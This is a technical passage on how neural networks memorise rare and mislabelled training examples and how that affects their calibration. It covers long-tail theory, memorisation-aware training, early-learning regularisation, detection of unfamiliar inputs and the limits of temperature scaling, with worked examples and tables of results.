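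Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on three text tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. On all three, removing the most memorised training examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of those sentences. One highly memorised positive sentence praised a film for having no clear hero and no outright villain. A model trained on how reviews usually use "no" would tend to associate that wording with a negative review.

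Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions instead of retraining the model. These functions use the loss's derivatives to estimate how a prediction would change if an example had less weight in training. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, that in deep networks such estimates often agree poorly with actual retraining. The removal tests are therefore better evidence than the individual scores.

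### Memorising a label without being certain of it

If a training set contains one hairless cat, the learner sees a single example whether the label is a correct "cat" or a mistaken "dog", so frequency alone can't separate a rare correct example from a mislabelled one. Usynin and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable at training time. That is strictly true in Feldman's model, where the inputs have no other structure for the learner to use. In practice, other evidence is sometimes available, such as a second annotator's opinion or the order in which a network learns its examples.

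Feldman's theorems concern the number of wrong predictions, which depends only on which class has the highest probability. Suppose memorising the hairless cat raises the probability of "cat" from 20% to 51% on all hairless cats. The network then classifies them correctly, which is all the accuracy gain that the theory predicts. Raising the probability further, to 99.9%, changes neither the accuracy nor the memorisation score.

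In the version of the model with 20% random labels, the best prediction for an example seen once is its recorded label, and the calibrated confidence is 82%. The training loss still pushes the network's confidence above 82%, as it did for the blurred photograph that had only one recorded label.

Without label noise, near-certainty would be justified in Feldman's model if the learner knew that a new input belonged to the same group as a training example, because every label is correct and holds for the whole group. The long-tail argument therefore supports predicting the recorded label on rare inputs, but the right confidence depends on how reliable the labels are and how often similar inputs share them.

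Usynin and colleagues define the memorisation score for any measure of performance, so it can take confidence into account. If it used the probability of the recorded label instead of accuracy, it would reflect a rise in that probability from 51% to 99.9%. Feldman's proof that memorising is necessary doesn't extend to that version of the score.

### How a network isolates one example

To memorise an outlier, a network has to raise one margin without moving the others. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study how this happens in a simple linear model. Imagine a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Each input has three parts:

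- a core feature, the animal itself, which depends only on the class
- a spurious feature, the background, which matches the class in 90% of the training pictures (cows on grass, camels on sand) but only half of the test pictures
- noise dimensions, random details that differ from picture to picture and have nothing to do with either the class or the background.

The background signal is five times as strong as the core feature, so the model learns it first. The background is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures correctly, all except the cows on sand and the camels on grass. These atypical examples are correctly labelled, but a model that relies on the background can't distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

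Without noise dimensions, the model can fit a picture of a camel on grass only by giving the animal more influence on the score than the background has. Training on these exceptions keeps shifting the weights towards the animal until the model classifies nearly all pictures by it, including new ones.

Noise dimensions make an outlier easier to fit. A gradient step on one example adds a small multiple of its input to the weights. Suppose there are 1,000 noise dimensions, each with a variance of 1. The dot product of an example's noise with itself is then about 1,000, but the dot product of the noise in two different examples is typically only about 32 in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Adding 0.0086 times one camel's noise to the weights raises its margin by 8.6, enough to take an outlier from −4 to 4.6, or 99% confidence. The same change typically moves any other picture's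 score by only about 0.3, up or down.

Once the model has memorised the exceptions, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so further training does little to move it towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues analysed the limit of a very large training set and very weak weight decay. They proved that, with enough noise dimensions and a strong enough background signal, the classifier uses the noise to memorise the exceptions and reaches 100% training accuracy, but on new inputs the noise has almost no effect and the classifier predicts whichever class the background suggests. If half of the new camels stand on grass, it does no better than chance. Without the noise dimensions, the classifier also reaches 100% training accuracy, but it uses the core feature and classifies new inputs correctly.

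The theorem covers only a linear model, and it is about which class the model predicts. Bayat and colleagues say the model predicts the background's class "confidently", but their proof doesn't establish how confident the model is.

A deep network builds its own features, so the details that isolate an example need not be present in the raw pixels. To find where in the network memorisation happens, Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer, again on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised examples close to others with the same recorded label, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

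Memorisation helps in Feldman's theory and does harm in Bayat and colleagues' theorem because the two make different assumptions about the exceptions. In Feldman's model, the model can't learn a rare group's label from anything else in the training set, and memorising one example improves predictions for the rest of its group. In the cow and camel problem, a pattern does explain the exceptions, but memorising them stops the model from learning it. The noise that identifies one camel never occurs again, so memorising it doesn't help the model classify any other picture.

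When labels are wrong, the same example-specific noise dimensions can help a model learn the general pattern. Bayat and colleagues show this with a regression problem in which the true values follow a smooth curve and the training values contain errors. When the noise dimensions were weak, the model learned the curve and used them to absorb the errors, so it still predicted new inputs well. When they were stronger, the model relied on them too much and learned only part of the curve. Without them, it had to bend its curve to fit every error, and it predicted new inputs poorly.

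### Memorisation-aware training

A network's predictions for its own training examples don't show which ones it has memorised. Bayat and colleagues therefore train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data, and each predicts labels for the half it has not seen. The training process also encourages both networks to rely on spurious features, so that they make mistakes on the exceptions. The researchers then correct the predictions for how often each true label occurs with each predicted label, which gives a held-out probability q for every class of every training example.

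Memorisation-aware training then adds log q to the main network's logits before computing the cross-entropy. Suppose the held-out probabilities q for a camel on grass are 90% cow and 10% camel. The shift lowers the camel logit by log 9, or 2.2, relative to the cow logit. The network's own margin must therefore reach 6.8 instead of 4.6 for the probability of "camel" in the loss to be 99%. For a camel on sand with the opposite held-out probabilities, a margin of 2.4 is enough. If the network's own logits are equal, the gradient on the camel logit is 0.9 for the camel on grass, nine times that for the camel on sand. The method thus gives hard examples more weight. For new inputs, the network uses its own logits without the shift.

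Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four data sets and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and spurious attribute with the lowest accuracy. In Waterbirds, the misleading feature is the background behind the bird. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour and the misleading feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the misleading feature is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments. For the results below, the developers knew the groups only in the validation set, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

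| Data set | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, memorisation-aware | Average, standard training | Average, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose on all four data sets, by 4.5 to 43.3 percentage points, but average accuracy fell on three. Two earlier methods did better on the worst group of Waterbirds, at about 90%. Without any group labels, the gain on CivilComments shrank to 0.9 points, but the other three data sets still improved by 5 to 36 points. Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds. Standard training produced higher scores for minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, while the new method made the scores lower and more even.

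Memorisation-aware training shifts the logits instead of giving hard examples more weight in the loss. In a small logistic regression, reweighting some examples changed the path of training but not the final boundary, while shifting the logits moved the boundary. However, the shift in that demonstration grew with the size of the model's weights, whereas the shift in memorisation-aware training is fixed. Once margins are large, the loss on an example with margin m is close to e^−m, so a fixed shift only multiplies the loss by a constant, as a weight would. The benefit of shifting may therefore depend on early stopping, which the method also uses.

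A held-out prediction will conflict with a wrong label just as it conflicts with the label of a camel on grass. If the auxiliary network gives the cat labelled "dog" a 99% probability of being a cat, the main network needs a margin of 9.2 in favour of "dog" before the probability used in the loss reaches 99% for that label. Memorisation-aware training would therefore push the network harder to fit this error than standard training does, whereas some methods for improving calibration drop such examples. Bayat and colleagues added no wrong labels to the four data sets and reported accuracy but not calibration, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

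## How confidence changes as outliers are memorised

The memorisation score compares finished networks, so it doesn't show when during training a network memorises an outlier. The timing matters for calibration, because a network trained on noisy labels can be underconfident early in training and overconfident by the end.

### The common pattern comes first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that deep networks can memorise pure noise but tend to learn simple patterns first. Well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout (which switches off random units during training), made noise harder to fit without reducing accuracy on new real data.

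Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) followed this process on CIFAR-10 in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the training labels at random and trained a ResNet-34 with cross-entropy. For each mislabelled picture, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label or another class. Early in training the network predicted the true class for many of these pictures, but it eventually memorised the wrong labels.

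A network can be surprisingly accurate early in training. Liu and colleagues quote an earlier result in which a smaller ResNet, trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced at random, reached 79.4% accuracy at its best point.

They also proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier with two classes. In their model, the inputs of one class scatter around a point v and those of the other around −v, where v has length 1. The scatter has standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions. A coin flip then replaces a share Δ of the labels, so half of the replaced labels are still correct. With Δ = 0.4, for example, 20% of the labels are wrong.

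At the start of training, the weights are random and every example changes them by about the same amount. The correctly labelled 80% move the weights towards v on average, and the mislabelled 20% move them the opposite way, so the average update is proportional to 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v. The rest of each update differs from example to example and mostly cancels out. The first steps therefore move the classifier towards the correct boundary despite the wrong labels.

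If σ is small enough, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99% by the time the weights' component along v reaches 0.1. That component is also the typical margin in favour of the true class, so with small training steps the classifier's confidence at this point is about 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52%. Liu and colleagues don't discuss calibration, but this classifier is extremely underconfident, because its predictions are nearly always right.

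### How the outliers take over

As the margins grow, the correctly labelled examples pull less and the mislabelled ones pull more. The table shows this for two classes with 20% of the labels wrong, and for a classifier that has learned only the common pattern and gives every example the same margin in favour of its true class.

| Margin for the true class | Confidence | Total pull of the correct 80% | Total pull of the wrong 20% |
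|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.380 | 0.105 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.038 | 0.191 |

The two groups balance at 80% confidence, which is the share of correct labels, just as the 55 cats and their one outlier balanced at 55/56. To lower its training loss further, the classifier has to find details that distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest.

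In the linear model, the scatter provides such details if there are enough dimensions. Liu and colleagues assume that p/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of training examples, lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With Δ = 0.4 and 10,000 examples, there would be between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions. Under this assumption, a linear boundary that fits every recorded label almost certainly exists for large data sets. Gradient descent eventually finds one, so the classifier memorises all the wrong labels.

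The theorem covers the beginning and end of training but little of the time between. When the margin reaches 0.1, the correctly labelled examples still have more than three times the total pull of the mislabelled ones, so the proof shows only that the balance has started to shift. It also doesn't establish how long memorisation takes, which a developer would need to know to stop training in time.

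### From underconfident to overconfident

Suppose again that there are two classes and each training label has a 20% chance of being flipped. Before memorisation, a network that has learned the common pattern gives the true class a probability of 80%. If the classes are easy to tell apart, it is right on nearly all test examples with clean labels, so it is underconfident by 20 percentage points. If the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, 80% of its predictions match them and it is perfectly calibrated.

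After interpolation, the network is close to 100% confident on the training examples and probably on new inputs too. Its accuracy on new inputs depends on how the memorised errors affect its predictions. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal proposed that a classifier's outputs on new inputs are distributed like its outputs on training inputs. If so, a network that has memorised wrong labels for 20% of its training examples would also misclassify 20% of new inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier behaves this way because it copies the label of the closest training example, so it repeats wrong labels as often as they occur.

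Such a network predicts 80% of clean test labels correctly. On equally noisy test labels, its prediction matches the label when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), so its accuracy is 68%.

| | Confidence | Clean test labels: accuracy | Clean: confidence minus accuracy | Noisy test labels: accuracy | Noisy: confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before memorisation | 80% | about 100% | −20 points | 80% | 0 |
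| After interpolation, if outputs reproduce the noise | about 100% | 80% | +20 points | 68% | +32 points |

When test labels are clean, the gap between average confidence and accuracy changes sign during a single training run. The two are equal at some point, but the network may still be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

How overconfident the network is on clean labels depends on how many new inputs it misclassifies because of memorised errors. If memorising a wrong label changed the prediction for that example and almost no others, as in the linear model with many noise dimensions, the network would be nearly 100% confident and nearly 100% correct on new inputs. Memorisation would then have removed the underconfidence without causing overconfidence. More generally, if memorised errors make a fully confident network misclassify a share s of new inputs, it is overconfident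 by s on clean labels. In this example, s would be between 0 and 20% if the errors were no more common on new inputs than in the training set.

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) split a network's calibration error on new data into its calibration error on the training set and the difference between the two. They report that deep networks are typically calibrated on their training sets. This makes sense for networks trained with cross-entropy, because a network that was too confident about its training labels could usually lower its loss by shrinking its logits.

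Carrell and colleagues also report that calibration error on new data increases by no more than the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and test error. The two-class example fits this result. Before memorisation, the network is wrong on 20% of noisy labels in both training and testing, so there is no generalisation gap, and there is no calibration error. After interpolation, the training error is 0% and the test error on noisy labels is 32%, so the gap is 32 points. The calibration error is also 32 points, which is the maximum possible under this limit.

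On this view, memorising outliers harms calibration when it opens a gap between training and test error. More data, heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and smaller networks should help if they narrow that gap, as Carrell and colleagues suggest. But a large gap doesn't guarantee poor calibration, because a network could be certain about every training example and still be less confident on new inputs, in line with its lower accuracy on them.

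A network whose outputs reproduce the noise can be calibrated on its training set but badly miscalibrated on new data, because matching the distribution of outputs doesn't ensure that the outputs match the labels. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that calibration error is similar on training and test data for two-class classifiers that meet a stronger condition, which also covers how outputs relate to labels. The interpolating network in the example can't meet that condition, since its calibration error is close to zero on the training set and 32 points on equally noisy test data.

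### Label noise in a text classifier

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured confidence at several noise levels. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a text, a question (such as which department should handle a support ticket) and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. A large language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples.

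Laya was fine-tuned for four passes over the training examples, either with the original labels or with some of them replaced. Symmetric noise replaces an answer with one of the other options at random. Confusable-pair noise always replaces it with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels ranked highest. The test labels stayed the same in every run.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
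|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20%, confusable pairs | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

Laya was overconfident with clean labels and underconfident in all four noisy runs. ECE alone doesn't reveal this change at the 10% noise level, because it was almost the same as with clean labels.

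The two kinds of noise produced almost the same average confidence at the 20% noise level. The model trained on confusable pairs was less underconfident mainly because it was less accurate. Mislabelled examples of a class all had the same wrong label, so the model could learn some of these errors as a pattern.

These results are what we would expect from a network that hasn't yet memorised its wrong labels. With symmetric noise, average confidence fell along with the share of correct labels and stayed 7 to 9 points below it. Zhao and colleagues also found underconfidence when they stopped training a network before it had fitted its noisy labels. But Khan and Misri did not measure how well Laya fitted its training labels, so we can't tell from their runs whether it had memorised any of the errors.

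Temperature scaling makes the results harder to interpret. Laya's training program sets aside 10% of the examples (at most 400) to fit temperatures. In the noisy runs, some of these examples also had wrong labels, which could make even a network that had memorised its training labels look underconfident. After interpolation, the network in the two-class example matches 68% of held-out noisy labels. If it gives every prediction the same confidence, a temperature fitted on such labels lowers that confidence to 68%. The network matches 80% of clean labels, so it goes from 20 points overconfident to 12 points underconfident.

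Khan and Misri acknowledge that none of their runs separates this effect from the effect of wrong labels during training. They had only one run per noisy condition, and their training program uses its own calibration-aware loss instead of plain cross-entropy. All the examples came from one language model, and an independent model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. The change of sign is large and consistent across the four noisy runs, but the exact numbers may not carry over to other models or to human labels.

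A separate comparison tested longer training on small sets of clean examples:

| Training examples | Passes over the data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
| 564 | 4 | 78.7% | 0.053 |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 0.131 |

Longer training more than doubled ECE in both cases, and neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The extra calibration error is probably overconfidence, since every model trained for four passes on clean labels was overconfident. These runs also fitted the temperatures on very few examples, only 14 in the smaller set.

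None of these studies measures the calibration of one network throughout training on noisy labels, from early learning to interpolation. Liu and colleagues trained a network until it memorised wrong labels, but reported only its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration but stopped training early. The evidence for underconfidence before memorisation is therefore more direct than the evidence for overconfidence afterwards, which comes mostly from networks trained without added noise. In one such network, which Soudry and colleagues trained for a long time, validation loss more than doubled.

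### Holding a network to its early predictions

If a network predicts the right class for many mislabelled examples early on, its early predictions can help protect it from the wrong labels later. Liu and colleagues use them in a method called early-learning regularisation. For each training example, they keep a running average t of the probabilities that the network has given it. They then add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with this average:

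L = −log p_y + λ log(1 − Σ_k p_k t_k).

The constant λ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is largest when p and t both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then strongly negative, which lowers the loss.

The cat photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 shows the effect on the gradient. Suppose its running average equals its current probabilities and λ is 3. A negative gradient pushes a logit up.

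| Class | Cross-entropy gradient, label "dog" | Added by the new term | Total, label "dog" | Total, label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +0.936 | −1.329 | −0.392 | −1.392 |
| dog | −0.953 | +0.962 | +0.009 | +1.009 |
| fox | +0.017 | +0.366 | +0.384 | +0.384 |

The push towards "dog" almost disappears, and training on the photograph now raises the cat logit despite the "dog" label. If the label is "cat", the photograph raises the cat logit much more strongly than under cross-entropy alone, where its gradient on that logit would be only −0.064. The method therefore weakens the effect of wrong labels and keeps correctly labelled examples contributing to the gradient.

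Liu and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-34 and random label noise. They took the cross-entropy results from an earlier paper.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, early-learning regularisation | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
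| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. This dataset has a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of those labels are wrong. Real errors are less random than simulated ones, so a network is more likely to learn some of them early, and the running average then preserves them.

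The same thing can happen to a rare example with a correct label. If the network first classifies a hairless cat as a dog, the added term pushes it to keep predicting "dog" even though the label is "cat". In data with many rare groups, the method may therefore lose some of the accuracy that Feldman's long-tail argument attributes to memorisation.

Preventing memorisation doesn't prevent overconfidence. Unlike cross-entropy's pull, the new term's pull on the predicted class doesn't fade as the network becomes more certain. Its formula implies that the pull approaches λ/2, provided the running average keeps up with the predictions. With λ = 3, the term keeps pushing the network towards certainty that even the mislabelled photograph shows a cat. This helps when the early prediction is right, because a network that would have stayed at 80% can become more confident, but it makes the network more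 certain of its mistake when the early prediction is wrong.

Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise also became nearly 100% confident on test images, its 91.2% accuracy would make it overconfident by about nine percentage points.

### Atypical examples and unfamiliar inputs

Correct labels can also have an unwanted effect late in training, when a network learns its hardest examples. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how well classifiers detect inputs that belong to none of their classes. They trained DenseNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tested it on pictures of textures, places and other subjects.

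Each picture's score is log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is high when the network produces large logits. A detector accepts a picture as familiar if its score is above a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are accepted. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that are also accepted.

The network detected unfamiliar pictures better around epoch 60 than at the end of training. After epoch 60 it became more confident on both CIFAR-10 pictures and unfamiliar ones, and the scores of the two groups overlapped more. Its loss on CIFAR-10 test pictures was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which performance on new pictures from the same source gets worse. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with other networks and learning-rate schedules.

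Many of the pictures the network still misclassified at epoch 60 looked atypical, which suggested that learning them had harmed detection. To test this, Zhu and colleagues went back to the network at epoch 60 and sorted training pictures by loss. They fine-tuned one copy on low-loss, typical pictures and another on the same number of high-loss, atypical pictures. They did this with two kinds of network, two data sets and three set sizes for each.

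| Network and data set | Pictures used | False positive rate after typical pictures | False positive rate after atypical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 59.9% | 66.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 52.3% | 66.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 80.0% | 86.9% |

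Training on atypical pictures led to a higher false positive rate than training on typical ones in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points. However, the network already classified all the typical pictures correctly, so training on them changed it little, while the atypical ones produced much larger gradients. The harm may therefore come partly from larger changes to the network, regardless of what the pictures show. Selecting pictures by their loss also groups mislabelled and ambiguous examples with rare but correct ones.

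Zhu and colleagues then tried to make a fully trained network forget its atypical examples. They switched off a small random share of its weights, which tends to make it misclassify these examples first, and measured the damaged network's average training loss. They used this value as a target for the intact network's loss, which further training raised when it was below the target and lowered when it was above. On ImageNet, the target was about 0.6. Because the network could no longer bring its training loss close to zero, it had to lose some of what it had memorised.

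| Network and data set | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, after forgetting | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 42.7% | 33.3% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 58.5% | 40.4% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 64.6% |

The procedure restored some of the lost ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by ten on CIFAR-100. Feldman's theory would predict a large loss for a data set with many rare groups, although the procedure changes the whole network, not just its memory of particular pictures. The benefit on CIFAR-100 was also doubtful. The chance that a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 76.3% before forgetting and 76.2% after.

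A variant avoids the loss of accuracy by leaving the original weights unchanged. It learns which connections to remove, uses the reduced network only for detection and keeps the original network for classification. Its false positive rate was 30.7% for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and 72.2% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced the average rate only from the original network's 57.5% to 55.0%, while the version that changes the weights reduced it to 47.3%.

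Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from being calibrated. A detector only has to give familiar inputs higher scores than unfamiliar ones. A network that is 99.9% confident on every cat and 99% confident on every teapot separates them perfectly, even though its confidence on the teapots is misplaced. A network can also be well calibrated on cats, dogs and foxes and still be highly confident that a teapot is a dog, because its calibration score includes no teapots.

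Confidence on unfamiliar pictures rose after epoch 60, which shows that the late stage of training affects inputs far from the training data. This rise isn't evidence that the network was overconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where its test loss was still falling.

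## Confident regions around training points, and the limits of rescaling

Suppose a network has memorised a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", and gives it a 99% probability of showing a dog. New photographs are almost never identical to a training example, so this can make the network overconfident on them only if it is also confident about photographs similar to the memorised one. In that case, developers could still try to correct the confidence after training, usually with temperature scaling.

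### How far the certainty extends

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, measured networks' confidence around training images. They trained five kinds of network on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A fourth training set held CIFAR-10 images with random labels, about 90% of which must have been wrong. They trained for 500 epochs, aiming for zero training error.

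For each training image, they found the Euclidean distance to the closest training image with a different label. They drew 500 random points around the original image at each of several fixed fractions of this distance, up to half, and recorded the probability that the network gave to the original image's label at each point.

The average probability stayed close to 100% out to about 0.2 to 0.3 of the distance, for every network and every training set. It also varied very little between images, so nearly every training image had a region of high confidence around it. The results on the randomly labelled set are the most relevant to outliers, because they show that a network can be as certain around a memorised wrong label as around a correct one. Some networks already showed this pattern on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs, and it largely persisted when Chidambaram and Ge used the full data sets.

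They found the size of these regions surprising. A shift of about 0.1 in a carefully chosen direction can change a network's prediction, while the closest image with another label was at least about 10 away. But a random step of length r typically moves only r/√3072, or about r/55, along any one direction, because the images have 3,072 pixel values. A random step of 2.5 therefore moves about 0.045 in the harmful direction, less than half of the 0.1 needed. Even a linear classifier would usually keep its prediction after such a step, so the number of dimensions explains much of the result.

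The random points are also training photographs with noise added, and new photographs don't look like that. A region can reach 30% of the way to the next class and still take up almost no space. If pictures varied in only 20 independent ways, a ball with 30% of the radius would fill 0.3^20 of the full ball, or about three parts in 100 billion. The experiment therefore shows that confidence extends beyond the training examples, but not how many new photographs fall inside these confident regions.

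A later version of the paper, with a new title, drops this experiment. It keeps a theorem about temperature scaling and instead checks the theorem's assumptions on the networks' logits. Chidambaram and Ge call this check an initial attempt.

### Two inputs with the same logits

Temperature scaling can't assign different confidences to inputs that have the same logits. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 4.6, which gives 99% confidence, on two equally common groups of pictures. Its predictions are right for 95% of the first group but only 55% of the second, perhaps because the classes look alike in the second group and the network has memorised individual labels.

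| Group | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling | Temperature this group needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 95% | 99% | 75% | 1.6 |
| Overlapping classes | 55% | 99% | 75% | 23 |

At any given temperature, both groups get the same confidence. Even if the true probabilities are known, the temperature that minimizes expected cross-entropy is about 4.2, which gives 75% confidence everywhere.

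The ECE is then zero, because predictions made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Yet that confidence is 20 points too low for one group and 20 points too high for the other. Chidambaram and Ge therefore measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much the expected cross-entropy exceeds that of the true probabilities. Here the expected cross-entropy is 0.562 for the scaled network and 0.443 for the true probabilities, so the divergence is 0.119.

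### The temperature-scaling theorem

The simplest version of the theorem has one input feature and k classes that come in pairs, such as cats and foxes. The inputs of each class are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The fox interval starts α after the cat interval starts, so the two overlap for a length of 1 − α. Where the cat and fox intervals overlap, the correct output is 50% cat and 50% fox. Other pairs lie far away.

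The network learns from N examples, where N is much larger than k, and must meet three conditions:

- At every training example, the logit of the recorded label exceeds all others by more than log k. This alone guarantees a probability of just over 50%.
- At every training example, the logits of the other classes differ from each other by no more than a constant.
- Around a fixed share of the training examples in the overlap, the recorded label's logit hardly changes within a distance of k/(4N).

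As the training set grows, that distance and the gaps between examples both shrink, so the neighbourhoods cover a fixed share of the overlap.

When a training example in the overlap has the label "cat", the correct probability for "fox" is still 50%. If the temperature is below 1, the margin stays above log k and "fox" gets less than 1/k. A temperature above 1 takes probability away from "cat", but the other logits are nearly equal, so that probability spreads over all k − 1 other classes and "fox" still gets only about 1/k, up to a constant factor.

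Whenever the animal is a fox, the loss is therefore about log k or more, whatever the temperature. The same holds throughout the neighbourhood. Adding up the neighbourhoods gives an average KL divergence of at least the order of

(1 − α − 1/k) log k.

A uniform guess over all k classes also has a divergence of order log k, so in this sense the network does no better than random guessing even when its temperature is fitted with the true distribution. The general theorem covers any number of input features. It requires that the classes be similar in size, that many of them overlap with a limited number of others, and that each overlap be fairly evenly filled.

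With 1,000 classes, suppose a memorised cat in the overlap has a logit of 12 for "cat" and 0 for everything else:

| Output | Cat | Fox | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 99.4% | 0.0006% | 5.31 |
| Best temperature (1.74) | 50% | 0.05% | 3.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.21 |
| Correct output | 50% | 50% | 0 |

After scaling, the network's confidence in "cat" is exactly right. The remaining error is all in the probability of "fox", which is a thousand times too low. The theorem thus concerns the probabilities of all classes, and a network can satisfy it even when its confidence is well calibrated. The theorem is also uninformative for tasks with few classes, where log k is small. Problems with confidence arise when clear pictures have the same logits as pictures in the overlap, as in the two-group example.

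The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the network kept "fox" as a clear runner-up, raising the temperature would restore much of that class's probability. Chidambaram and Ge report that the second-highest logit was near zero in their fully trained networks, which supports the condition for those networks.

### Tests with overlap and label noise

Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory on artificial data from Gaussian distributions, which they moved closer together to increase the overlap between classes. As they lowered the parameter that sets the position of the centres from 0.25 to 0.05, calibration after temperature scaling became much worse. Nearly all predictions remained in the highest and lowest of 15 confidence groups. At 0.25, accuracy in the highest group was close to perfect, so the high confidence was justified. Accuracy had dropped sharply at 0.05, but confidence was still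 high.

They also tested image networks with label noise, which creates overlap because similar pictures then have different labels. They trained these networks to fit all their labels, without data augmentation or weight decay. The last column gives the loss of a model that assigns the same probability to every class.

| Data set | Label noise | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Loss after temperature scaling | Loss with equal probabilities |
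|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.232 | 0.226 | 2.01 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 0.364 | 0.354 | 3.21 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.564 | 0.554 | 5.95 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.455 | 0.437 | 5.50 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 0.512 | 0.489 | 6.38 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 0.610 | 0.585 | 8.02 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 25% | 0.214 | 0.207 | 1.68 | 2.30 |
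| SVHN | 50% | 0.488 | 0.480 | 4.18 | 2.30 |

Calibration error rose steeply with label noise on all three data sets, and the predictions clustered in the highest-confidence group. This is more direct evidence of overconfidence after memorisation than the studies of early training provide. Some of the rise may come from scoring, since a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error.

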